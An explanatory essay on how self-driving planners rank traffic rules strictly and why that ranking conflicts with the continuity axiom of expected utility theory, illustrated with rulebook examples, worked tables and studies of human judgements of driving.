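# Strictly ranked rules in driving planners and the continuity axiom of expected utility

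## Background: how a planner chooses, and what the expected-utility axioms require

A self-driving vehicle's planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. It has to avoid collisions, obey traffic law, make progress and keep the ride comfortable, and these aims conflict in ordinary traffic. Some developers settle the conflicts by ranking the rules strictly, so that no gain in legality or comfort can make up for any increase in collision risk. Such a ranking is incompatible with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, whose continuity axiom implies that a small enough chance of a very bad outcome is worth accepting for a modest gain. This matters beyond driving because a well-known argument about advanced AI depends on the assumption that capable agents will eventually satisfy all of the theory's axioms.

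### The planning cycle

A planner repeats a short cycle throughout a drive. It forecasts what other road users will do, generates candidate trajectories (each a path and speed profile over the planning horizon), and scores them. The vehicle follows the best-scoring trajectory briefly, then the cycle starts again with new sensor data. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning because the end of the plan keeps moving ahead of the car.

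PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, illustrates the steps. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one part of a larger system and describes how it works. PDM-Closed picks a sequence of lane centrelines and forecasts the movement of other road users by assuming each keeps its current velocity. It builds 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lateral positions: on the centreline and one metre to either side. It simulates how the car would move along each candidate, then scores the results for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. If it predicts a collision within two seconds, it can override the result with an emergency brake.

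Other planners differ mostly in where the candidates come from. The planner in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) draws random control signals around a reference, simulates the resulting motions, discards those with a predicted safety violation and scores the rest. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) uses a set of trajectories fixed in advance. In *CLOVER* (2026), a neural network proposes candidates that cover four seconds in half-second steps, and a learned scorer predicts how well each will do on collision avoidance, drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. The axioms of expected utility concern only the comparison of candidates, so they apply in the same way to learned and hand-written planners.

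### Weighted scores and strict priority

Suppose a car has stopped ahead, and the next lane is empty but lies across a solid line that the vehicle may not legally cross. The planner can either brake hard and stay in its lane or cross the line and pass. Each of three rules gives every outcome a non-negative violation score, which is zero when the outcome satisfies the rule. The collision score is the impact speed in metres per second, the line score is the number of seconds spent over the line, and the comfort score is a number of points on a discomfort scale. Crossing scores 0 for collision, 2 for the line and 1 for comfort. Braking scores 0 for the line and 5 for comfort, and its collision score depends on how late the planner detected the stopped car.

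A weighted score multiplies each violation by a finite weight and adds the results, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest total. Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares the candidates on the top rule and uses a lower rule only to break ties on all the higher ones. If collision ranks first, the line second and comfort third, and their weights are 100, 10 and 1, the two methods choose as follows:

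| Impact speed if the vehicle brakes | Weighted score of braking | Weighted score of crossing | Choice by weighted score | Choice by strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 5 | 21 | brake | brake |
| 0.1 m/s | 15 | 21 | brake | cross |
| 1 m/s | 105 | 21 | cross | cross |

The two methods disagree only in the middle row, where a planner using the weighted score brakes and accepts a very slow touch to avoid two seconds over the line. Raising the collision weight to 1,000 removes the disagreement at 0.1 m/s but not at lower speeds. At 0.01 m/s, braking scores 15, which is still less than 21, so that planner brakes. A planner using strict priority crosses the line at any impact speed above zero.

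Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, consider nearly the same case, in which a vehicle is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle and a double solid line lies beside it. They rank the collision rule above the line rule, so the vehicle crosses the line. Their formalism, the rulebook, also lets a designer leave some pairs of rules unranked. They report that their company, nuTonomy, used rulebooks on its self-driving cars. Researchers still use strict priority. For example, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) ranks avoiding a collision above keeping a three-second gap when a vehicle merges onto a highway.

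Many planners mix the two methods, and it can be hard to tell which one governs a given choice. In the full system built by Le Large and colleagues, a verifier discards every candidate with a predicted at-fault collision in the next two seconds, however comfortable the candidate is. If no candidate survives, the car makes an emergency stop. Otherwise, the system scores each survivor by taking a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort, with weights of 7, 5 and 2, and multiplying it by a "safety gate" that includes a collision factor. The gate looks like a strict priority, but the collision factor falls only in proportion to how much the vehicle overlaps the other object. A grazing contact leaves the factor close to 1, so for small contacts the gate works like a weight. A candidate that grazes another car after the two-second window can therefore outscore a slower one that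 avoids contact.

### Outcomes and lotteries

The table above assumes that the planner knows what will happen. In practice, it has to choose before it knows the outcome, which, as Censi and colleagues use the term, includes the movements of every road user, not just the vehicle's. Crossing the line may end in a clean pass, or in a collision if the stopped driver pulls out. Choosing a trajectory therefore means choosing a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds that the trajectory itself shifts the probabilities. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to step out if the vehicle slows near a crosswalk.

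A mixture of two lotteries A and B, written pA + (1−p)B, yields A with probability p and B otherwise. If A is a clean pass and C a collision, then 0.999A + 0.001C is a pass with a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision. Mixtures are lotteries too, and the two distinctive axioms of expected utility theory are about them.

Some planners already follow expected-utility theory, though their papers don't mention it. The planner in *CoPlanner* (2025) scores each candidate over eight seconds in several predicted futures and averages the scores. This is an expected-utility calculation in which the score is the utility and every future is equally probable.

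### The four axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which a ranking of lotteries is equivalent to ranking them by the expected value of a single number. The conditions are four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states in their usual modern form. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B means "A is better than B", and A ∼ B means "A and B are equally good". The letters stand for any lotteries, including outcomes that are certain.

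Completeness requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair of options A and B, with both holding when they tie. A planner that has no ranking, not even a tie, between hitting a dog and denting a parked car violates this axiom. Wongpiromsarn gives animal safety and property safety as an example of two rules that a designer might leave unranked.

Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If slowing down is at least as good as changing lanes, and changing lanes is at least as good as stopping on the shoulder, then slowing down is at least as good as stopping on the shoulder.

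Independence requires that two lotteries keep their order when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Suppose a stone has a 5% chance of cracking the windscreen and ending the manoeuvre whichever trajectory the planner picks. That shared chance should not affect whether the planner ranks braking above crossing.

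Continuity requires that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some p between 0 and 1. For example, if a planner ranks a clean pass above hard braking, and hard braking above a collision, then there must be some probability of collision at which it ranks attempting the pass and braking equally.

Independence and continuity both have critics. The Allais paradox is an objection to independence. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Both options in the first pair include a 66% chance of $2,400, and replacing it with a 66% chance of nothing gives the second pair. Switching from the safer option to the riskier one therefore violates independence.

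The objection to continuity is closer to the driving case. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of death for $10. This shows that people act as if they trade off risks, but not that someone who refused every such trade would be making a mistake. A planner with strict priorities is built to refuse them.

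### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the four axioms are exactly what a utility function needs. In the version that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give, a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u that assigns a real number to each outcome such that

A ≽ B if and only if Σ A(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ B(o)·u(o),

where A(o) is the probability that lottery A gives to outcome o, and each sum runs over all outcomes. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, have formalised the result, so that a computer can check the proof.

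The function u is unique except for its scale and zero point, so any other utility function for the same ranking has the form au + b, with a greater than 0. For example, a planner might treat hard braking as exactly as good as passing with a 1-in-10,000 risk of collision. If a clean pass has utility 1 and a collision has utility 0, braking has utility 0.9999. If a clean pass has utility 0 and a collision has utility −10,000, braking has utility −1. Both scales describe the same ranking, and on both, a collision is 10,000 times as far below a clean pass as hard braking is. This ratio comes from the collision risk at which the planner is indifferent between braking and passing, and without continuity there may be no such risk.

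Ranking outcomes that are known with certainty requires much weaker assumptions. If there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity are enough for an ordinal utility, which gives each outcome a number that records only its place in the order. Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. So numbers that reproduce a planner's ranking of known outcomes do not yet give its designer a utility function for risky ones.

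### Two forms of continuity

Continuity as stated above requires an exact tie. Many authors instead use the Archimedean property, which does not require one. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there must be probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. In the driving case, some risk of collision must be small enough that passing still beats braking, and some risk short of certainty must be large enough that braking beats passing.

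Given the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence), the choice of form makes no difference. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021) collects results showing that several forms of continuity, including the Archimedean one, then each guarantee a utility function. Without independence, the forms are not equivalent. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) considers rankings that are only complete and transitive. For these, the exact-tie form implies the Archimedean one, provided that some option always lies between any two unequal options, but the converse fails. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018) reports the same kind of gap between the Archimedean property and mixture continuity, which is related to the exact-tie form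 but stronger.

A planner can fail the exact-tie form of continuity and pass the Archimedean form on the same three options. For example, a planner might value a clean pass at 10, subtract the probability of collision, and subtract a further 5 if that probability exceeds 1%. It values hard braking at 7. Passing at a risk of 0.5% scores 9.995, which is better than braking, while passing at 2% scores 4.98, which is worse. No level of risk gives a score of exactly 7. With a clean pass, hard braking and a collision as the three options, the planner therefore fails the exact-tie form but passes the Archimedean one. However, the Archimedean form must hold for every set of three options, and it fails if the best option is instead a pass at exactly 1% risk. That pass scores 9.99, but mixing in any further chance of collision drops it below braking. Checking a single set of options is therefore not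 enough to establish either form.

### Coherence arguments

A coherence argument starts from the claim that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms can end up with less than it could have had, by its own ranking. The standard example is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off by that ranking. An agent that prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and so end up with what it started with, minus the payments. Proponents conclude that capable agents will avoid such losses and so will behave as if they maximised expected utility. A planner with strict priorities is a useful test because its designers chose the ranking deliberately and wrote it down, so anyone can check it against each axiom. If it ranks every rule and compares trajectories by their expected violations, it satisfies completeness,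 transitivity and independence, and fails only continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner showing that rankings of this sort still have expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, compared from the first entry down, instead of a single number. If no series of trades can exploit such a planner, then an agent can avoid exploitation without having a utility function in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, strict priority exposes the planner to losses that its designers may not have considered.

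## Ranking trajectories whose outcomes are known

Some planners, such as PDM-Closed, forecast a single future. Each trajectory then has one outcome, so ranking the outcomes ranks the trajectories without any need for probabilities. A designer who wants strict priorities must still decide whether to rank every pair of rules and how finely to measure violations, and both decisions change how the car drives.

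### From rules to an order on outcomes

A rulebook turns the order of its rules into an order on outcomes. Censi and colleagues exclude no outcome in advance, because every available outcome may be terrible and the car must still take the least bad one. They also let two rules share a rank. If r(x) is the violation score that rule r gives to outcome x, their definition is:

x ≽ y if and only if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y).

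Under this definition, x may do worse than y on a rule only if x does better, even slightly, on a more important rule. Censi and colleagues prove that this order is transitive for every rulebook, and that two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single order from most to least important, the definition reduces to strict priority.

In this version of the stopped-car example, the planner detects the car so late that hard braking still ends in a collision at 0.5 m/s. The vehicle can instead cross the solid line, either with a sharp swerve out and back or with a gentler pass that keeps it over the line for longer. Avoiding collisions ranks first, obeying traffic law second and comfort third.

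| Manoeuvre | Collision (impact speed, m/s) | Traffic law (seconds over the line) | Comfort (discomfort points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp swerve | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Gentle pass | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Brake in lane | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The planner compares collision scores first, which puts braking last. The two passes tie at zero, so the planner compares them on traffic law, and the swerve wins because it spends two seconds less over the line. The planner never compares comfort, although the gentle pass is clearly more comfortable. If it had detected the stopped car early enough to brake without contact, all three manoeuvres would tie on collision, and braking would win on traffic law despite being the least comfortable.

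### Unranked rules and completeness

Now suppose that the designer keeps collision on top but does not rank traffic law and comfort against each other. Both passes still beat braking. The swerve is worse than the gentle pass on comfort, and the gentle pass is worse on traffic law. They tie on collision, so neither makes up for its loss on a higher rule. Neither pass is therefore at least as good as the other, which violates completeness.

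The rulebook leaves the original swerve and the gentle pass unranked rather than tied, as a small improvement to the swerve shows. A slightly smoother swerve that scores 3.5 on comfort instead of 4, and is otherwise the same, is better than the original. If the original tied with the gentle pass, transitivity would make the smoother swerve better than the gentle pass too. But the smoother swerve is still worse than the gentle pass on comfort and better on traffic law, so the rulebook leaves that pair unranked as well.

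Two outcomes can be incomparable even when both are known with certainty, so this failure is separate from continuity, which is an axiom about probabilistic mixtures of outcomes. Ranking traffic law above comfort makes every pair of outcomes comparable, but the planner still has a strict priority, which conflicts with continuity.

Giving the two rules equal rank still leaves the two passes unranked, because under the definition above only a gain on a strictly higher rule can make up for a loss. To rank the passes, the designer has to merge the rules into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights. Censi and colleagues did this for a car that had to change lanes near an intersection. They summed a penalty for changing lanes too close to the intersection and a weighted penalty for turning, and the car's path depended on the weight. A rulebook can therefore use weights within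 a rank and strict priority between ranks.

Censi and colleagues regard gaps in the ranking as useful, because a specification should constrain engineers only where there is a reason to. In their example, a car meets an obstacle and can stop behind it, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Getting past the obstacle ranks above both clearance and lane keeping, which are unranked relative to each other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and neither squeezing past nor crossing ranks above the other. Squeezing past becomes the best option if the designer then ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crossing becomes the best if the designer ranks clearance higher.

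They also prove that refining a rulebook by ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the very bottom preserves all its existing strict preferences. A regulator could therefore publish a short national rulebook, and each manufacturer could complete it in these ways without overturning any of it. Inserting a new rule higher up may not preserve those preferences.

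A moving car has to choose a trajectory even when its rulebook doesn't rank the options, so it needs another way to decide. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook of 14 rules with people's judgements of simulated driving. In 118 of 1,682 pairs of drives, the rulebook ranked neither drive above the other, mostly because its designers had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. The researchers settled those pairs with a small decision tree trained on the human judgements. In some of the 118 pairs, neither drive broke any rule, and the definition of Censi and colleagues would make these ties rather than unranked pairs.

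### Yes/no and graded violations

The simplest score for a rule is 0 if the outcome satisfies it and 1 if not. Censi and colleagues advise against this, using a speed limit of 45 km/h as their example. If an emergency forces the car over the limit, a yes/no rule scores 46 km/h and 90 km/h the same. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

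Under strict priority, though, grading a rule also removes the ties that lower rules depend on. In the table above, a yes/no rule for traffic law would give both passes a score of 1, and the planner would then choose the gentle pass for comfort. With the graded rule, comfort matters only between trajectories that spend exactly the same time over the line.

The effect is worst for quantities that vary continuously, such as clearance. If a designer ranks clearance above traffic law and counts every extra centimetre as an improvement, clearance decides nearly every comparison, because two trajectories almost never leave exactly the same gap. The rules below it rarely affect the ranking. A path that leaves 3.01 metres ranks above one that leaves 3.00 metres, even if it spends ten seconds longer on the wrong side of the road.

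The usual fix is to ignore extra clearance once the gap is large enough. In their overtaking experiment, Censi and colleagues scored clearance as max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the smallest sideways gap to the parked vehicle and C₀ is the required gap. If C₀ is one metre, gaps of 3.00 and 3.01 metres both score zero, so the ranking depends on the lower rules.

This works only if at least two candidates satisfy the rule. On a narrow street where the best two trajectories leave 0.81 and 0.80 metres, they score 0.19 and 0.20, and a difference of one centimetre again outweighs all the lower-ranked rules. The choice of C₀ therefore matters far more than it would in a weighted score, since a value that is slightly too large can force the car to break other rules for no good reason. In one case reported by Helou and colleagues, the rulebook ranked a drive in which the car changed lanes to stay clear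 of an off-road pedestrian above one that stayed closer. All 14 people who compared the two videos preferred the closer drive, and the researchers concluded that the required clearance may have been too strict.

### Solving in order of priority

A planner with a short list of candidates can compare them directly, as in the table. One that searches over every trajectory the vehicle could follow needs another method, and the standard one solves a separate optimisation problem for each rule:

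1. Minimise the violation of the top rule over all feasible trajectories, and record the minimum, v₁.
2. Minimise the violation of the second rule, considering only trajectories that score exactly v₁ on the first, and record v₂.
3. Continue down the ranking, adding one more fixed value each time.

With the three manoeuvres above, the first step gives a minimum of zero and removes braking. The second gives a minimum of two seconds over the line and removes the gentle pass. Only one manoeuvre remains, so comfort doesn't affect the choice. Each step also narrows the set of trajectories the next step can search, which makes the method slow and sometimes brittle.

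Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues had earlier worked up from the bottom of the ranking in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They first tried to satisfy every rule. If no trajectory could do so, they allowed violations of the least important group of rules, then of the next group, and so on until the problem had a solution. The strict order determined only which rules the car could break. They then minimised a weighted sum of the violations of the relaxed rules, with larger weights for more important rules.

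Xiao and colleagues also used the ranking to grade finished trajectories, failing any for which they could find a better alternative. In one scenario, a hand-drawn path obeyed the minimum-speed rule but came slightly too close to a moving vehicle, a violation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm found an alternative that kept the full clearance but violated the minimum-speed rule by 0.742. The original path failed because clearance ranked above minimum speed. The researchers acknowledged that failing trajectories over slight differences could produce an undesirably high failure rate and suggested a "provisional pass" for such cases.

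They also departed from their own ranking in the same scenario. The algorithm's first solution was to stop behind a parked vehicle, which broke only the minimum-speed rule, the least important of the eight. They judged that this might not be desirable and let the car leave its lane instead, although their ranking treats that as a more serious violation.

### A planner that replaces the ranking with levels

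*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the lack of ties between trajectories and the computation needed to solve for the rules in order. It illustrates the first problem with two trajectories whose violations of a higher and a lower rule are (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). Strict priority selects the first trajectory because its violation of the higher rule is 0.001 smaller, although it violates the lower rule far more.

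Their planner, published in April 2026, expresses its rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the car always stays in its lane" or "the car eventually makes progress". For a given trajectory, each statement has a number called its robustness, which is negative if the trajectory violates the statement. The violation score is the absolute value of the robustness when it is negative, and zero when the rule is satisfied.

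Standard robustness measures capture either how far a trajectory departs from a rule or for how long, but not both. Two overtaking paths that cross the lane boundary by the same distance can get the same score even if only one returns to the lane. Halder and colleagues therefore combine distance and duration in one measure, with an adjustable weight between them.

The planner then sorts each violation into one of a limited number of levels, with level 0 for no violation. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall in the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. Grouping violations this way restores ties even among trajectories that break a rule, which the cut-off at C₀ cannot do.

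Because each rule has finitely many levels, the planner can also pack all the scores into a single whole number. In the paper's example, a vehicle has broken down ahead, and the rules are collision avoidance, progress and lane keeping, ranked in that order. They have one, six and three levels above zero, which take one, three and two binary digits, so the packed score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping.

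| Trajectory | Collision level | Progress level | Lane level | Packed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes without returning, with slightly more progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Progress and lane keeping together can add at most 27 points, so a collision, at 32, always outweighs them. The packed score therefore reproduces the strict ranking of the levels, which makes it an ordinal utility for known outcomes. A planner can minimise the score in a single search.

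However, levels can reverse the original order. The third trajectory makes slightly more progress than the second, so it ranks higher by the exact scores. But both fall in the same progress level, so lane keeping determines their order and the second ranks higher. Halder and colleagues measured the extra violation these reversals caused in 10,000 randomly generated test problems and found that it shrank as they added levels. Two nearly identical violations on opposite sides of a level boundary still count as different, and the higher rule then overrides every rule below it.

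The planner samples random steering and acceleration commands, simulates the results, moves towards those with the lowest scores and repeats this 20 times. Halder and colleagues tested it with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, predicting that other road users would keep a constant velocity. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average. Solving for the rules in order of rank with the same search method took 4.9 seconds and found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods found trajectories of nearly equal quality. The simulated car replanned every 0.2 seconds, so a planner that takes 0.38 seconds would have to run faster or replan less often to drive on a road.

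In these tests, Halder and colleagues scored collision as yes or no and gave most of the other rules 31 levels each. This brings back the weakness that Censi and colleagues warned of. If every available trajectory ends in a collision, a slow impact scores the same as a fast one on the collision rule, so the choice depends on less important rules. Halder and colleagues note that a designer could choose more levels. They also intend the planner as a fallback for when no trajectory satisfies every rule, and recommend that an operator or an automated check approve its choice before the car follows it.

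### Where the ranking comes from

The formalism works with any ranking, so the designer needs some other reason to put one rule above another. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and consider the rest of the order open to discussion. They think priorities that concern safety and liability should be set by regulations written after public debate, not by engineers alone.

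In one of their experiments, such a decision determines which vehicle the car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards it, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. It can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and has the faster collision. Because the priority is strict, it would stay in its lane however much faster that collision was.

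The law could settle some of these questions. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) amended Germany's Road Traffic Act to provide for autonomous driving. Section 1e of the amended act requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system. According to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the vehicles may not prioritise one human life over another.

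That prohibition restricts how a designer may compare harm to different people. A designer could respect it by measuring harm to everyone on the same scale, as the kinetic-energy rule does. The prohibition does not settle whether a planner may accept a very small harm to a person in exchange for a large gain in something else. A legal priority for human life over property would not settle this either. A planner with a strict ranking and a planner that gives human life a very large weight in a score would both wreck the car to save a pedestrian. They would choose differently only when the harm to the person is very small or very unlikely. Such a legal priority is therefore good evidence that human life matters far more than property, but weak evidence for a strict ranking.

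Another source is the judgement of ordinary drivers. Helou and colleagues simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios and showed pairs of videos of the same scenario to 65 people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. The participants made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, each time choosing the more reasonable drive. Experts had written the 14-rule rulebook without seeing these data. They ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, and avoiding collisions with vehicles second.

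On the pairs it could rank, the rulebook agreed with the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. The median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time, so a hand-written strict ranking came fairly close to matching an individual person's accuracy. But a weighted sum of rule violations, fitted to the judgements by logistic regression, did just as well as the rulebook. It reached 79.1% on all pairs, compared with 78.4% for the rulebook with its gaps filled by the decision tree, and this difference is well within the variation across test runs. The rulebook's accuracy is therefore no evidence that people rank rules strictly, though it is impressive for a model that its designers didn't fit to the data.

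People's judgments of one pair of videos count directly against strict ranking. In the first drive, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the second, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which the rulebook treats as more serious. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the second drive. Helou and colleagues suggest that a less strict ranking could ignore violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

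Both of those rules are in the middle of the ranking, however, and the case for strictness is strongest at the top, where the study supports the experts' order. In a choice between hitting a vulnerable road user and hitting a vehicle, 29 of 34 people preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked hitting the vehicle as better, but the logistic regression and a more complex learned model both ranked hitting the vulnerable road user as better. This is a serious objection to weights fitted only to such data, although a designer could correct the problem by giving collisions with people more weight.

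It still doesn't show that people would refuse every trade-off involving a collision, because both options in that pair were collisions. Testing that would require comparing a barely perceptible contact with a long and flagrant breach of traffic law, and Helou and colleagues report no such pair. Their videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so they were poorly suited to testing very slight collisions. Each video also showed a completed drive, so nobody had to judge how much extra collision risk would be acceptable for a more lawful or comfortable trip.

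## Extending the ranking to uncertain outcomes, and where continuity fails

Continuity is an axiom about lotteries, so it does not apply to a planner that ranks only fully predicted trajectories. The planner of Halder and colleagues, for example, assumes that every other road user keeps a constant velocity, so it never has to compare a certain delay with a possible collision. It therefore neither satisfies nor violates continuity. A strict ranking can violate the axiom only once someone decides how the planner should treat risk.

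The ranking of known outcomes does not determine how a planner should choose when outcomes are uncertain. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, the packed scores were 5 for passing and returning to the lane, 20 for staying behind and 48 for colliding, with lower scores better. A designer could extend the ranking to risk by averaging these scores, though Halder and colleagues do not propose this. A pass with collision probability r would then score 5 + 43r, which beats staying behind whenever r is below 15/43, or about 35%. This planner satisfies continuity on these three outcomes, because the two options tie at exactly 15/43. But it is a terrible planner, because it accepts a one-in-three chance of a crash to get past an obstacle. Another designer could rank every known outcome the same way but refuse any risk of collision, however small.

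Conversely, Stefánsson (2021) points out in *Continuity and catastrophic risk* that someone who wants as much income as possible when outcomes are certain may still violate continuity when choosing between gambles.

### Comparing expected violations

The most natural extension keeps the order of the rules and replaces each violation score with its expected value. The planner compares expected violations of the top rule and turns to a lower rule only if they tie. Wongpiromsarn adds this option to rulebooks, which previously could be used to judge a drive only once everyone's movements were known. Now each trajectory has a distribution of possible violation scores for every rule. The designer chooses how to summarise that distribution (by its expected value, worst case, a quantile or a tail average) and how much risk to accept. The resulting order on trajectories is transitive whichever summary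 the designer chooses.

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road, 25 metres from a group of pedestrians on the pavement. An accident in Romania inspired the example. A Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car. The pedestrians' behaviour in the example depends partly on what the car does, because some of them take slowing down as an invitation to cross.

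| Scenario | Probability | Manoeuvres after which a pedestrian enters the road |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on the pavement | 98% | None |
| Someone trips or steps out without looking | 0.1% | All |
| Someone crosses if the car slows at all | 0.9% | Slowing gently, braking to a stop |
| Someone crosses if the car slows by more than 3 m/s² | 1% | Braking to a stop |

The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and its violation score is the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, measured in metres of deviation. Traffic flow and comfort both rank below lane keeping. Flow is measured by how far the car's lowest speed falls short of the limit, and comfort by the square of any deceleration beyond 1 m/s². The rulebook does not rank flow and comfort against each other.

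| Manoeuvre | Chance that a pedestrian enters | Collision score if one does | Expected collision score | Lane | Flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently (1 m/s²) | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop (4.5 m/s²) | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Hold 15 m/s and move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the planner compares expected violations and accepts no risk, it ranks slowing gently last, because slowing makes a pedestrian ten times as likely to step out and lowers the collision score only from 225 to 175. A planner that assumed the car's action had no effect on pedestrians would have ranked slowing above holding speed. Braking to a stop and moving over both bring the expected collision score to zero, so the lane-keeping rule decides between them and the car brakes to a stop. Moving over would have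 caused no delay or discomfort, but the rules on time and comfort rank below lane keeping.

Now let the chance of someone stepping out without looking be p instead of 0.1%. Holding speed has an expected collision score of 225p, and braking still scores zero. Braking therefore ranks higher for any p above zero, even 1 in a billion. The order flips only when p is exactly zero, because the two manoeuvres then tie on collision and lane keeping, and holding speed is better on both remaining rules.

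Wongpiromsarn proves a result that seems to justify such choices. If an alternative has a lower risk than the best trajectory on one rule, the best trajectory has a positive probability of doing better than the alternative on some rule of no lower priority. The paper calls optimal trajectories rational in this sense. But that probability may be one in a billion, so the result doesn't show that the reason for braking is a good one.

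The zero score for braking is also sensitive to small errors. A car braking from 15 m/s at 4.5 m/s² stops in exactly the 25 metres available. If the brakes manage only 4.4 m/s², the car reaches the pedestrians at about 2.2 m/s, which gives a collision score of 5. With a 2% chance that someone is in the road, the expected score is 0.1. An error of about 2% in the estimated braking performance is therefore enough to change the best option from a full stop to a one-metre shift.

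### Why continuity fails

Let A be uneventful driving, B hard braking without a collision, and C a collision. The planner ranks A above B and B above C. The collision rule gives A and B a score of zero and C a positive score c, so the mixture pA + (1−p)C has an expected collision score of (1−p)c.

If p equals 1, the mixture is just A, which is better than B. If p is less than 1, the mixture has a positive expected collision score and B has a score of zero, so the mixture is worse than B. No value of p produces a tie, so the exact-tie form of continuity fails. The Archimedean form also fails, because it requires some p strictly between 0 and 1 at which the mixture is better than B. Both failures matter because authors differ over which form they assume. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, uses the Archimedean form.

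It follows that no real-valued utility function represents the planner's ranking. Such a function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C), and as p approached 1, the expected utility of the mixture would approach u(A) and exceed u(B) before p reached 1. For example, with utilities of 0 for uneventful driving, −1 for hard braking and −1,000,000,000 for a collision, the planner would not brake hard if the collision risk was below one in a billion. A larger penalty would lower this threshold, but not to zero.

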